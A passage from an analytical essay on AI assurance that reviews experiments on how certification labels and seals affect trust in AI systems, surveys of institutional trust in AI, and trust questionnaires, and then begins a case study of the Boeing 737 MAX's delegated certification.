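Nearly all of these measures produce documents for experts. *Assuring trustworthy AI* (Guo, Foster and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach hierarchical because it shows that a system complies with criteria set in advance. The paper contrasts it with relational assurance, which aims to increase the confidence of the people a system affects. Its review of 90 research and policy documents found mostly hierarchical strategies, and it recommends combining the two approaches. The review shows what researchers and officials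 write about, but does not indicate which approach works better.

The case for a relational element is that users and experts need different information. Dykstra lists what each party should know. An auditor needs the claims, the evidence, the assumptions, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining uncertainty. A patient needs to know what decision affected them and how to challenge it, which a certificate of accuracy would not include.

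Expert criteria may also omit something people care about. Purves, Sturm and Madock argue in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a system that helps decide whether someone receives a benefit or a penalty is trustworthy only if it is competent, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and comes with public evidence of both. A credit model might predict defaults accurately but treat a payment missed during a hospital stay like any other missed payment. An auditor who checked only accuracy would pass the model, even though borrowers could have explained why it was unfair.

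Relational assurance can also create unwarranted trust. Friendly meetings and visible displays of care, which Kroeger would count as facework, can make people more confident without improving the system. A relational measure should therefore face the same causal test as a certificate, which is whether people would have been less confident if the system had been worse. An open day at the mole checker's offices would probably fail this test. A panel of patients with the power to demand and publish separate results for dark skin would be much more likely to pass.

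## Experiments on certificates, seals and labels for AI

A certificate can pass on what an auditor knows only if people notice it and respond to it. Since about 2023, researchers have tested how people respond to certificates for AI. In most of these experiments, they describe an AI system to a few hundred people online, show some of them a certificate, seal or label, and ask everyone how much they trust the system. The three words mean much the same thing here: a mark showing that a system met somebody's standard.

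### Trust in a system that people have only read about

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reported an early positive result. The researchers surveyed 302 people, a sample that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning or music recommendation, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services that pass an outside audit. Participants rated the same two uses again, supposing that the AI had earned the label.

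Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI also rose, by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively. The researchers call these effects small to medium, but they compared the average change with how much the change varied from person to person. The gain in high-stakes trust is only about 0.3 standard deviations of the initial ratings.

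Even this estimate is probably too high. Nobody rated the same AI twice without a label, so the survey cannot show how far the ratings would have risen anyway. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said yes. Those participants would have seemed inconsistent if they had left their ratings unchanged. The larger gain for high-stakes uses is also hard to interpret, because the low-stakes ratings started higher and had less room to rise.

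It is also unclear what participants were trusting the AI to do. The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability (which includes keeping the service running) and "fair user interaction". A patient cannot learn from them how often a medical AI gets the diagnosis right. In interviews with 12 other people before the survey, some noticed this gap and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" as the foundation intended. The label gave participants a reason to trust the AI more to protect their data, but not to trust its diagnoses more, and a single question about trust cannot separate the two.

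De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of repeated ratings in *Beyond Black Boxes* by showing the label to only some participants. In their first experiment, 128 volunteers imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional system that decides which applicants get an interview. On a seven-point scale, those who saw a label for "trustworthy AI" rated the system's competence 0.95 points higher than those who did not, and its goodwill and integrity 0.84 points higher. Their intention to use such systems was 1.10 points higher.

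The second experiment, with 232 volunteers, used the same system and label, but the label raised ratings of competence by 2.06 points, more than twice as much as in the first. Both samples came from social media and direct messages, and nothing in the design explains the gap, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Some participants saw a longer label that also listed the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They rated the system's competence another 0.55 points higher, although the label was their only evidence that the system met those requirements.

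The third and most informative experiment had 846 participants, recruited to represent the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Half judged high-stakes systems, which handle job or university applications, and half judged low-stakes systems, which recommend music or television series. The label raised ratings of competence from 4.27 to 5.06, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Unlike in the Swiss survey, the effect was about the same for high and low stakes.

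### Systems without a label

Everyone in the third experiment also rated a second system, which the researchers said had not received a label. Participants who had seen a label on the first system rated the second system's competence at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no label. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. The differences are about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. The second system was no worse when it followed a labelled one, so the contrast alone seems to have lowered trust in it.

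The effect may be weaker for most products without a certificate, because they carry no notice saying so. Whether the effect is fair depends on why the label is missing. The system may have failed an audit, its developer may have expected it to fail, or nobody may have examined it yet. If a system can only have or lack a label, people can't tell from a missing label which of these reasons applies.

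Christina Pfeuffer, a psychologist, tested three-level labels modeled on the European food label that grades nutritional value. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that showed a low, intermediate or high level of data security and privacy. Trust rose with the level, and anxiety fell. Labels in words produced more trust than traffic-light labels, but people said they would pay more for a high rating shown as a traffic light.

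Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, repeated the test in a more realistic setting, with product pictures, invented brands and advertising slogans. The traffic light now stood for overall trustworthiness according to the European Commission's seven requirements. The 100 participants, who lived in Germany or Austria, again trusted products more when the label showed a higher level of trustworthiness, and were more willing to accept and use them. The slogans made no difference to trust. People who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the label, trusting products with a green light more and those with a red light less.

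The data were about $10^{231}$ times more likely if the level affected trust than if it did not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the size of the effect.

In both studies, people trusted a product with no label about as much as one with an intermediate label. Unlike sceptical buyers, they mostly did not ask why the label was missing. If a scheme is voluntary, a company that expects a red rating can decline to take part, and people will trust its product about as much as an average one. Graded labels therefore help most when the law requires companies to display them, because buyers can then see a bad result.

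### Seals that made no difference

Other experiments found that seals had little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust, but did increase it among participants who trusted the seal's issuer. This may mean that a seal works only when people trust its issuer, though trusting people might also think well of both issuers and machines.

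The same participants most wanted seals for formal verification, the kind they understood least. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the cases that somebody tried. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, give the example of an automated financial adviser. In slightly simplified form, engineers might prove that

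$$\forall x:\ \text{RiskAverse}(x) \rightarrow \text{LowRisk}(f(x))$$

where $x$ is a customer's answers to a questionnaire and $f(x)$ is the portfolio that the system recommends. If the proof succeeds, no cautious customer will ever get a risky portfolio, however unusual the rest of their answers. If it fails, the engineers get an example of a customer for whom the system goes wrong. The proof covers only this one property, and a low-risk portfolio can still lose money.

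Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser to invest. For some, the adviser was a robo-adviser called FinBot, with no further information about its quality. For others, FinBot came with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, or with a formal proof that it worked correctly. A comparison group had a human adviser.

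| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. Tausch and colleagues suggest that verification may still have influenced how much people invested, perhaps without their noticing, because the median investment was €15,000 higher with verification. But the differences in investment between the three versions of FinBot were not statistically significant ($p = 0.54$). The average investments for the verified and the plain FinBot differed by only about €4,300, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants also favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so the median could have shifted a lot if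 a few people had chosen differently. Seals may influence people unconsciously, but this experiment provides little evidence that they do.

The certificate and the proof did make people feel that they understood better how FinBot worked, though the effect was small and significant only between the verified FinBot and the plain one. Feeling better informed did not lead them to trust it more. This was reasonable if they had read the descriptions carefully, because the researchers told them that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly, and that the proof promised correct results but did not ensure proper standards and processes. Few real seals state their limits so plainly, and people often misread those that do not. Tausch and colleagues cite a study from the early days of online shopping in which consumers took a seal for a website's business and security practices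 as a sign that its products were good.

### What happens when people use the system

In these experiments, participants judged systems they had never used. In *Certified But Imperfect* (Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues, 2026), however, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. The AI was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable. The researchers measured trust and vigilance (how closely people meant to watch for mistakes) before and after use, and how people used the AI's advice. The results below come from a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

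Before use, participants trusted systems certified by an auditor more than uncertified ones (average ratings of 3.53 and 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant with them (3.67 and 3.87). After use, the certificate had no direct effect on trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability had the strongest influence on both.

This agrees with Lee and See's view that trust starts from whatever information is available first. The small fall in vigilance is more worrying, because new users of a certified system are most at risk before they have seen enough of its mistakes to correct their first impression.

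The certificate did have an indirect effect on trust after use. When a system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations if they had been told it was certified, and those who were more disappointed tended to trust it less. A certificate can therefore make an unreliable system's failures more damaging to its reputation. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for the other results, because the researchers could decide who saw a certificate but not who felt disappointed, and disappointed people may have differed in other ways.

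The study reports that certification improved "appropriate reliance" on unreliable systems, because people followed the AI's correct advice more often. This is an improvement only if they did not also follow its wrong advice more often. Suppose an unreliable AI judges whether each of 20 samples is infested or clean, and is right about 12 of them. Someone who always follows its advice will accept all 12 correct judgments, but also all 8 wrong ones.

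| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a certificate | 6 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 20 |
| With a certificate | 9 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 20 |

The certificate raises the share of correct advice that people follow from 50% to 75%, but it also raises the share of wrong advice they follow by the same amount. People agree with the AI more often, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad. They get one more answer right only because the AI is right more often than not. To show that certificates improve judgement, researchers would have to find that people followed more of the correct advice without following more of the wrong advice.

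Experience can be a poor guide too. Once participants had decided how much to invest, Tausch and colleagues told half of them that their adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. An investment of €50,000 would have grown to about €80,500 or shrunk to about €42,900. Trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations, a far larger effect than that of any certificate or proof, even though participants had been told that the market was partly responsible for the result.

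One result of this kind is weak evidence. Suppose that a good adviser makes money in 70% of five-year periods and a bad one in 50%, and that an investor thinks that either kind is equally likely. After a gain, the probability that the adviser is good is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.58$$

A pass from an auditor who passes 95% of good advisers and 20% of bad ones would raise the probability that an adviser is good from 0.50 to 0.83. An investor who responds strongly to an investment gain but hardly at all to the audit gives more weight to the weaker evidence.

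Many people never find out whether a system was right. A laboratory worker can confirm an infestation with another test, but a rejected job applicant never learns how they would have done in the job. Without that feedback, a certificate's initial effect on the applicant's trust could last much longer than it did among the 644 participants.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor explains their results. The table compares five of them.

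| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect on stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | Same people, before and after learning of the label | Up 9.1 (high stakes) or 6.6 (low stakes) out of 100 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | 846 | Different people, with or without a label | Rating of competence up 0.8 on a scale of 1 to 7 |
| Pfeuffer, 2026 | 100 | Same people, with three levels of label or none | Rose with the level |
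| Tausch and colleagues | 520 | Different people, with a certificate, a proof or neither | None |
| *Certified But Imperfect* | 644 | Certificate or none, before and after use | Up 0.34 before use; no direct effect afterwards |

The amount of other information participants had probably matters most. MyJob's participants knew little about the system except what it was for and whether it had a label. FinBot's participants saw pictures of the bank's website, answered questions about their finances and read about a portfolio before they decided. A label that stands out in a short description may have little influence among so many other details. The results after use also fit this explanation, since using a system shows people how well it performs, which is the most relevant detail.

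Direct comparison makes labels more noticeable. Pfeuffer's participants saw labels of every colour within a few minutes, so they could hardly miss that only the colour changed. The Swiss participants rated the same AI with and without a label. People who see only one certified product, as FinBot's users did, have nothing to compare it with.

Tausch and colleagues mention another explanation, a "trust tipping point" above which a seal adds nothing because people already trust the system enough. The Swiss results are consistent with this, since trust rose most where it started lowest. It does not explain the FinBot result very well, because trust in the plain version averaged 3.16 on a five-point scale, which left plenty of room to rise.

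The difference between what people say and what they do explains less than one might expect, because most of the studies measured only ratings. Tausch and colleagues asked participants how much they would invest from an imagined inheritance. Stated trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in these amounts, so the two were related but far from identical, as Lee and See would predict. Only *Certified But Imperfect* recorded how people used a system's advice, and there the certificate affected reliance even though it no longer had a direct effect on trust. This is some evidence that ratings alone can leave out part of a certificate's effect.

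### Who should award the certificate

When the Swiss researchers asked who should award a label, 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) compared consumers' approval of different certifiers in an online experiment covering four kinds of decision that AI might make. Participants gave the government the highest approval and preferred non-profit certifiers to for-profit ones.

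In interviews for *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* (Abdelwahab Gaballah, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), 15 AI experts and 15 laypeople shared this preference for independent certifiers, but laypeople thought more highly of certification than experts did. Laypeople preferred annual checks, while experts preferred a check whenever the developer updated the system. The experts' choice suits software better, because an annual certificate can go out of date within weeks.

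People can approve of a certifier without trusting the systems it certifies, and the experiments do not show that a well-known name is enough to create that trust. TÜV is famous in Germany, but its certificate did not increase trust in FinBot. De Almeida and colleagues attributed their label to an unnamed foundation and found large effects. Perhaps people who trust TÜV to inspect brakes do not assume that it can judge an investment algorithm. The unnamed foundation's label also came with a description of the expert panel that had examined the system. A fair test would put the same certificate on the same system, change only the issuer, and measure trust in the system rather than approval of the issuer.

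### What a label adds to warranted trust

For a label to produce warranted trust, the auditor has to give it to good systems more often than to bad ones, and people have to trust labelled systems more than unlabelled ones. Suppose the auditor labels a share $a$ of good systems and a share $b$ of bad ones, and that average trust is $T_L$ with the label and $T_0$ without it. If people know nothing else about the systems, the difference between their average trust in good systems and in bad ones is

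$$[aT_L + (1-a)T_0] - [bT_L + (1-b)T_0] = (a-b)(T_L - T_0)$$

The experiments measure the second factor, $T_L - T_0$. In the Swiss survey it was 9.1 points for high-stakes uses. If an auditor passed 95% of good systems and 20% of bad ones, a label with this effect would make people trust good systems about 6.8 points more than bad ones. If the auditor passed 80% of the bad ones instead, the difference would be only 1.4 points. If the auditor passed good and bad systems equally often, there would be no difference, however strongly people responded to the label.

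None of these experiments varied the auditor's accuracy. In *Certified But Imperfect*, reliable and unreliable systems alike carried certificates, so a certificate gave no information about reliability. Participants' extra initial trust in certified systems was therefore unwarranted, and they were right to disregard the certificate once they had seen how the system performed. The experiment shows that people can stop relying on an uninformative certificate when they get feedback, but not whether they would have kept using one that had proved accurate.

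In the formula, $T_0$ falls and the gap widens when people lose trust in unlabelled systems. This helps if a strict auditor has examined every system, because most of the unlabelled ones are then bad. But if the auditor is slow and has examined only a few, the loss of trust mainly hurts good systems that are still waiting to be examined.

Researchers could test whether people trust a certificate more when it comes from a better auditor. They could tell one group that the auditor passes a fifth of bad systems and another group that it passes four-fifths, and compare how much each group trusts a certified system. In a harder version, participants would get no figures and would instead watch the auditor's past decisions turn out right or wrong. If both groups trusted the certificate equally, better auditors would still keep more bad systems off the market, but people would rely on a bad auditor's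 certificate as much as a good one's.

Testing whether a label helps people trust the right systems requires systems that really are good or bad. MyJob is fictional and has no accuracy, so nobody's trust in it can be too high or too low. Pfeuffer paired products with labels at random to separate the effect of the label from that of the product's appearance. She also argues that nobody yet has objective criteria for sorting real AI products into levels. But random pairing meant that products with a green light were no better than those with a red one. The results therefore show that people understood the label, but not whether following it would have helped them.

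Experiments with imaginary products also leave out the years over which people learn how much to trust a label. Participants look at a label because a researcher shows it to them, whereas someone installing an app may never notice it. Companies can misuse labels. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets European standards. Some manufacturers have put it on products that do not meet them. Other organisations responded by adding more quality labels, which left shoppers with more marks to tell apart.

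## Surveys and questionnaires on where trust in AI comes from

Most people form a view of AI without seeing any label, so experiments on labels cannot explain how much they already trust it. Surveys can at least show whether people who trust AI also trust the institutions around it. Knowles and Richards argue that public trust in AI depends on whoever oversees it, which implies that the same people should trust both.

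*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. A University of Melbourne team ran the study independently, with partial funding from the accountancy and consulting firm KPMG. Each participant answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of AI: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. In most countries the sample matched the population in age, gender and region, although samples from emerging economies tended to include too many university graduates.

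Forty-six per cent of participants were willing to trust AI, with 57% willing in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, but only 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. That last share ranged from 73% in India to 23% in New Zealand.

83% of participants were not aware of any laws, regulations or government policies on AI in their own country. Even if all of the other 17% thought the rules adequate, about a quarter of all participants must have been satisfied with rules they had never heard of. This can be reasonable, since people also rely on the water supply without knowing the rules that govern it. But their answers then reflect a general expectation about government and are little evidence about the laws on AI.

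A comparison with the European Union supports the same conclusion. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, but people living under it were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know of any AI rules or to think them adequate. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that their survey came too early, since the first obligations did not apply until February 2025. That is plausible, and a later survey would better test whether people notice a real change in the law.

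### What predicts trust

Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling to find out which attitudes go with trust. This statistical method estimates several relationships at once and allows for measurement error. The researchers compared four possible predictors of trust and estimated how each was related to acceptance, meaning approval of the use of AI.

| Predictor | What it covers | Coefficient for trust | Direct coefficient for acceptance |
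|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Belief that laws and safeguards are sufficient; confidence in organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Benefits | Expecting good results from AI | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Knowledge | Understanding of AI, skill in using it, training | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Risks | Concern about harm from AI | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. If two people give the same answers about benefits, knowledge and risks but are one standard deviation apart on institutions, the model predicts a difference of 0.62 standard deviations in their trust. Trust in turn predicts acceptance, with a coefficient of 0.43, so the whole association between institutions and acceptance is

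$$0.17 + 0.62 \times 0.43 \approx 0.44$$

compared with about 0.32 for benefits. Together the predictors account for 79% of the variance in trust.

Gillespie and colleagues' previous survey, which covered 17 countries in 2022, produced a similar model. Their 2025 survey, still the edition on their university page in June 2026, repeats the result with better measures of knowledge. The association is therefore fairly stable, but the two surveys are of the same kind and have the same weaknesses.

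One weakness of the model is that it counts banks, retailers and large technology companies as institutions, alongside governments, universities and hospitals. The coefficient of 0.62 therefore combines trust in the overseers, which Knowles and Richards had in mind, with trust in the companies they oversee. Regulation does seem to matter separately, since its perceived adequacy had a correlation of 0.67 with trust, compared with 0.54 for confidence in the organisations.

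The questions about institutions and trust also overlap. Participants rated whether "the current law helps ensure the use of AI is safe" for the institutional measure, and whether AI applications are safe and secure to use for the trust measure. Anyone who thinks AI is safe will probably agree with both. Another institutional statement, that there are enough safeguards to make the participant feel comfortable with AI, is nearly a question about trust. Some of that 79% may come from asking people much the same thing twice.

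### Why the coefficients do not establish a cause

Gillespie and colleagues call their predictors "drivers" of trust and say the institutional one has the strongest influence. In their notes on method, however, they warn readers not to infer causes from self-reports collected on a single occasion.

Some people are simply more trusting than others, or more inclined to agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them. Suppose this general tendency has a correlation of 0.8 with people's ratings of regulation and also 0.8 with their trust in AI, and that nothing else connects the two. The ratings would still have a correlation of

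$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

with trust, which is close to the 0.67 in the survey. Better laws would then do nothing for trust. The figure of 0.8 is invented, and rather high, but a weaker tendency could still account for much of the association.

Trust in AI could also lead people to believe that the safeguards are sufficient. A person who finds a chatbot useful every day may conclude that the rules must be good enough. Income could also explain the link, because 69% of people with high incomes thought the safeguards sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes, and those with high incomes were also about twice as likely to trust AI. They may have had better experiences with both institutions and technology.

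The team's published averages for the 17 countries in both surveys allow a rough check. In the later survey, people were more willing to rely on AI in countries where they rated the safeguards higher, and the correlation between the two averages is about 0.95. The correlation between the changes in these averages since 2022 is only about 0.30. In South Korea, the average rating of the safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. In Japan, the safeguards rating rose slightly and willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.0 to 3.3. Seventeen countries are too few to rule out a stronger link between the changes, and the team surveyed different people each time. Still, these results are roughly what one would expect if lasting differences between countries, such as optimism about technology, explained most of the association.

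Across all 17 countries, willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. The average rating of the safeguards did not change, so something else must have caused the fall. Gillespie and colleagues think that people learned about AI's faults by using it more, an explanation closer to Lee and See's account of trust than to an institutional one.

Independent polling from Australia also suggests that attitudes are getting worse. In June 2026, Roy Morgan reported in *Bunnings is Australia's most trusted brand* that distrust of AI brands such as OpenAI and Palantir had continued to grow. In the Melbourne surveys, Australians' willingness to rely on AI had fallen from 3.9 to 3.5. The two results are compatible but concern different things, because a person can distrust OpenAI as a company and still rely on ChatGPT for a recipe. Roy Morgan's finding also does not show whether weak regulation was the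 reason for the growing distrust.

Surveys can ask people directly what would make them trust AI instead of inferring it statistically, but the answers are still people's predictions of their own reactions. In the Melbourne study, an average of 83% of participants agreed that they would be more willing to trust a system with assurances such as monitoring of its accuracy or a right to keep their data out of it. Checking by an independent third party came last, at 74%, while the other seven assurances were all between 82% and 86%. This result fits poorly with the expectation that trust depends mostly on auditors, but it may only mean that people find "assured by an independent third party" vague. In the experiment with the FinBot robo-adviser, however, even a real certifier's name made no difference to trust.

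Survey results cannot show that people's trust in AI is warranted, because respondents could give the same answers whether a regulator was removing bad systems or approving everything.

### Two questionnaires that disagree

How well surveys like this one measure institutional trust depends on their questions. Automation researchers have worked on their own questions for longer, and have found that two well-regarded questionnaires about the same machine can produce different results.

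In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed a questionnaire by asking people to describe trust and judge which words had similar meanings. It has 12 statements, some about trust and some about distrust. In 2017, Chancey and colleagues started from theory instead. They adapted an existing questionnaire on trust in computers to give separate scores for Lee and See's three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose.

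*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024), which Chancey co-wrote, compares the two. The researchers reanalysed answers from 129 students in four experiments that used a simple flight simulator. The students did a tracking task while watching a set of gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm. Factor analysis tests whether the answers to questions meant to belong together rise and fall together.

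The two questionnaires were only weakly related. Students who scored high for trust on Jian's tended to score somewhat higher on all three of Chancey's scales, but their distrust scores predicted none of them. Even within Jian's questionnaire, distrust was not the reverse of trust. This makes sense if people can trust a system in one respect and distrust it in another. For example, a patient may believe a mole checker's diagnoses but suspect the company of selling the photographs. Researchers who reverse the distrust scores and add them to the trust scores lose the difference between the two.

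The choice of questionnaire can change the result of an experiment. In one of the four experiments, students doing three tasks at once reported more trust in the alarm than students doing two, but only on Jian's questionnaire; Chancey's showed no difference. The researchers conclude that arguments based on Lee and See's theory should not rely on Jian's questionnaire to measure trust, because its distrust statements may measure something outside the theory.

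Performance, process and purpose did emerge as distinct factors, which is more encouraging for the operator model. In an experiment from the same series, students rated the alarm's performance and process lower when the tracking task became harder, but not its purpose. This is a further reason to keep the factors separate, and it fits Lee and See's view that purpose depends less on a machine's particular actions.

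The "purpose" scale may not measure what its name suggests, however. Chancey and colleagues formed it by renaming a group of questions that the earlier questionnaire called "faith". The analysis shows that people answer these questions differently from the ones about performance and process, but not that they are thinking about why somebody built the machine. The faith questions in the pasteurisation experiments had the same defect. The evidence is also limited to students using one simple alarm, and one of the researchers helped design the questionnaire that did better.

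### Asking about an auditor

Replacing "the system" with "the auditor" in either questionnaire would not produce a tested measure. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used Jian's questionnaire, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undo the validation. Even unaltered, Jian's questionnaire may not be a sound starting point. Expert reviewers for a database of scales at George Mason University point out that the questionnaire's developers tested words, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the final statements. *Positive bias in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey* found that the original version biases people towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered.

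Rewording would not be enough either, because an auditor does a different job from the machine. The questions below are examples for the mole checker.

| Basis | Question about the machine | Question about the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does it usually recognise a melanoma? | Does it usually refuse to pass a tool that misses melanomas? |
| Process | Do I understand how it reaches an answer? | Do I know what it examines, and what the company can hide from it? |
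| Purpose | Did its makers build it for what I am using it for? | Does it work for patients or for the company that pays it? |

The performance question changes most when the questionnaire is about an auditor instead of a machine. An operator can see a machine succeed, but a patient has almost nothing to observe, because an auditor's most valuable successes are tools that never reach the public. The process question becomes easier in one way, since a layperson who could not follow a neural network can understand that an auditor saw only the company's own figures. The purpose question becomes one about motives and money, which have little relevance in the operator questionnaires. An auditor questionnaire would also need a question about whether the auditor can stop a company from selling a tool that fails, which has no counterpart for a machine.

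Trust in the auditor and trust in the tool need separate scores so that researchers can test whether one affects the other. Research on other institutions suggests that trust in the auditor might itself have several dimensions. PytlikZillig, Hamm and colleagues (2016), in *The dimensionality of trust-relevant constructs in four institutional domains*, studied attitudes to the police, local government, state government and the management of natural resources. They measured nine to twelve attitudes related to trust, and the best-fitting models kept them all separate. However, Mancini, Moroney and Howieson (2025), in *A general factor for trust?*, say it is still unclear whether the dimensions in the many existing questionnaires are statistically distinguishable.

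The larger difficulty is that respondents may lack experience with what they are rating. The students in the flight simulator had just used the alarm they were rating, but most people could not name an AI auditor. A questionnaire should therefore let respondents say they don't know. Researchers could also ask about an auditor that does not exist. If people rate it about as highly as the real ones, their answers mostly reflect a general willingness to trust.

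A survey should include at least one question whose answer researchers can check, unlike a rating out of seven. They could ask, "If 100 unsafe tools applied, how many would this auditor pass?", then send the auditor tools with known faults and compare the results with the public's guesses. If the auditor passes 80 of the 100 and the average guess is 20, the public trusts the auditor far too much, regardless of its other answers.

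## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. Researchers can rarely find out what an auditor missed, but they can in this case because two crashes led investigators to open the records of both the manufacturer and the regulator. Both crashes involved flight-control software that most of the aircraft's pilots had never heard of. The pilots depended on engineers and officials to understand the software, each of whom understood only part of it.

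Two investigations cover the certification in detail. At the FAA's request, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities produced the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The House report, written by staff of the committee's Democratic majority, is harsher in tone but takes many of its technical findings from the joint review.

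### What the software did

The MAX is a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger, repositioned engines made it handle badly in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing's engineers considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that these did not solve the problem, and turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed too large an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It could do this repeatedly if the reading stayed high.

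The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so a single false reading could activate it. These sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military refuelling aircraft. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

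### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a nearly new MAX. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser's movements or the use of the switches.

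Another crew took off in the same aircraft the following morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, according to Ethiopia's interim accident report, which the House committee used. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346.

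The software was only one cause of the Lion Air crash. Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, explains that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. The factors that the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces include the missing log entries and the crew's handling of the emergency, which showed weaknesses that instructors had noticed during training. The House committee replies that the captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours. Both points can be true, and neither justifies the certification, which relied on ordinary pilots to save the aircraft from this kind of fault.

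### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. The agency authorised a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees to act on its behalf. They were supposed to check their employer's designs against the FAA's requirements as the FAA would. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and dealt with five families of Boeing aircraft. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans.

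Most aviation regulators delegate some certification work because manufacturers employ engineers with expertise that a regulator would struggle to recruit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation is not inherently unsafe if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA did not stay closely involved with MCAS. It initially kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that covered the software, but delegated approval of one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft. It delegated the second just after rejecting a draft because some of the information needed correcting.

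The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. These employees audited the company's work from inside its offices and had limited freedom to talk to the regulator. Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle technical concerns inside the company before involving the FAA's experts.

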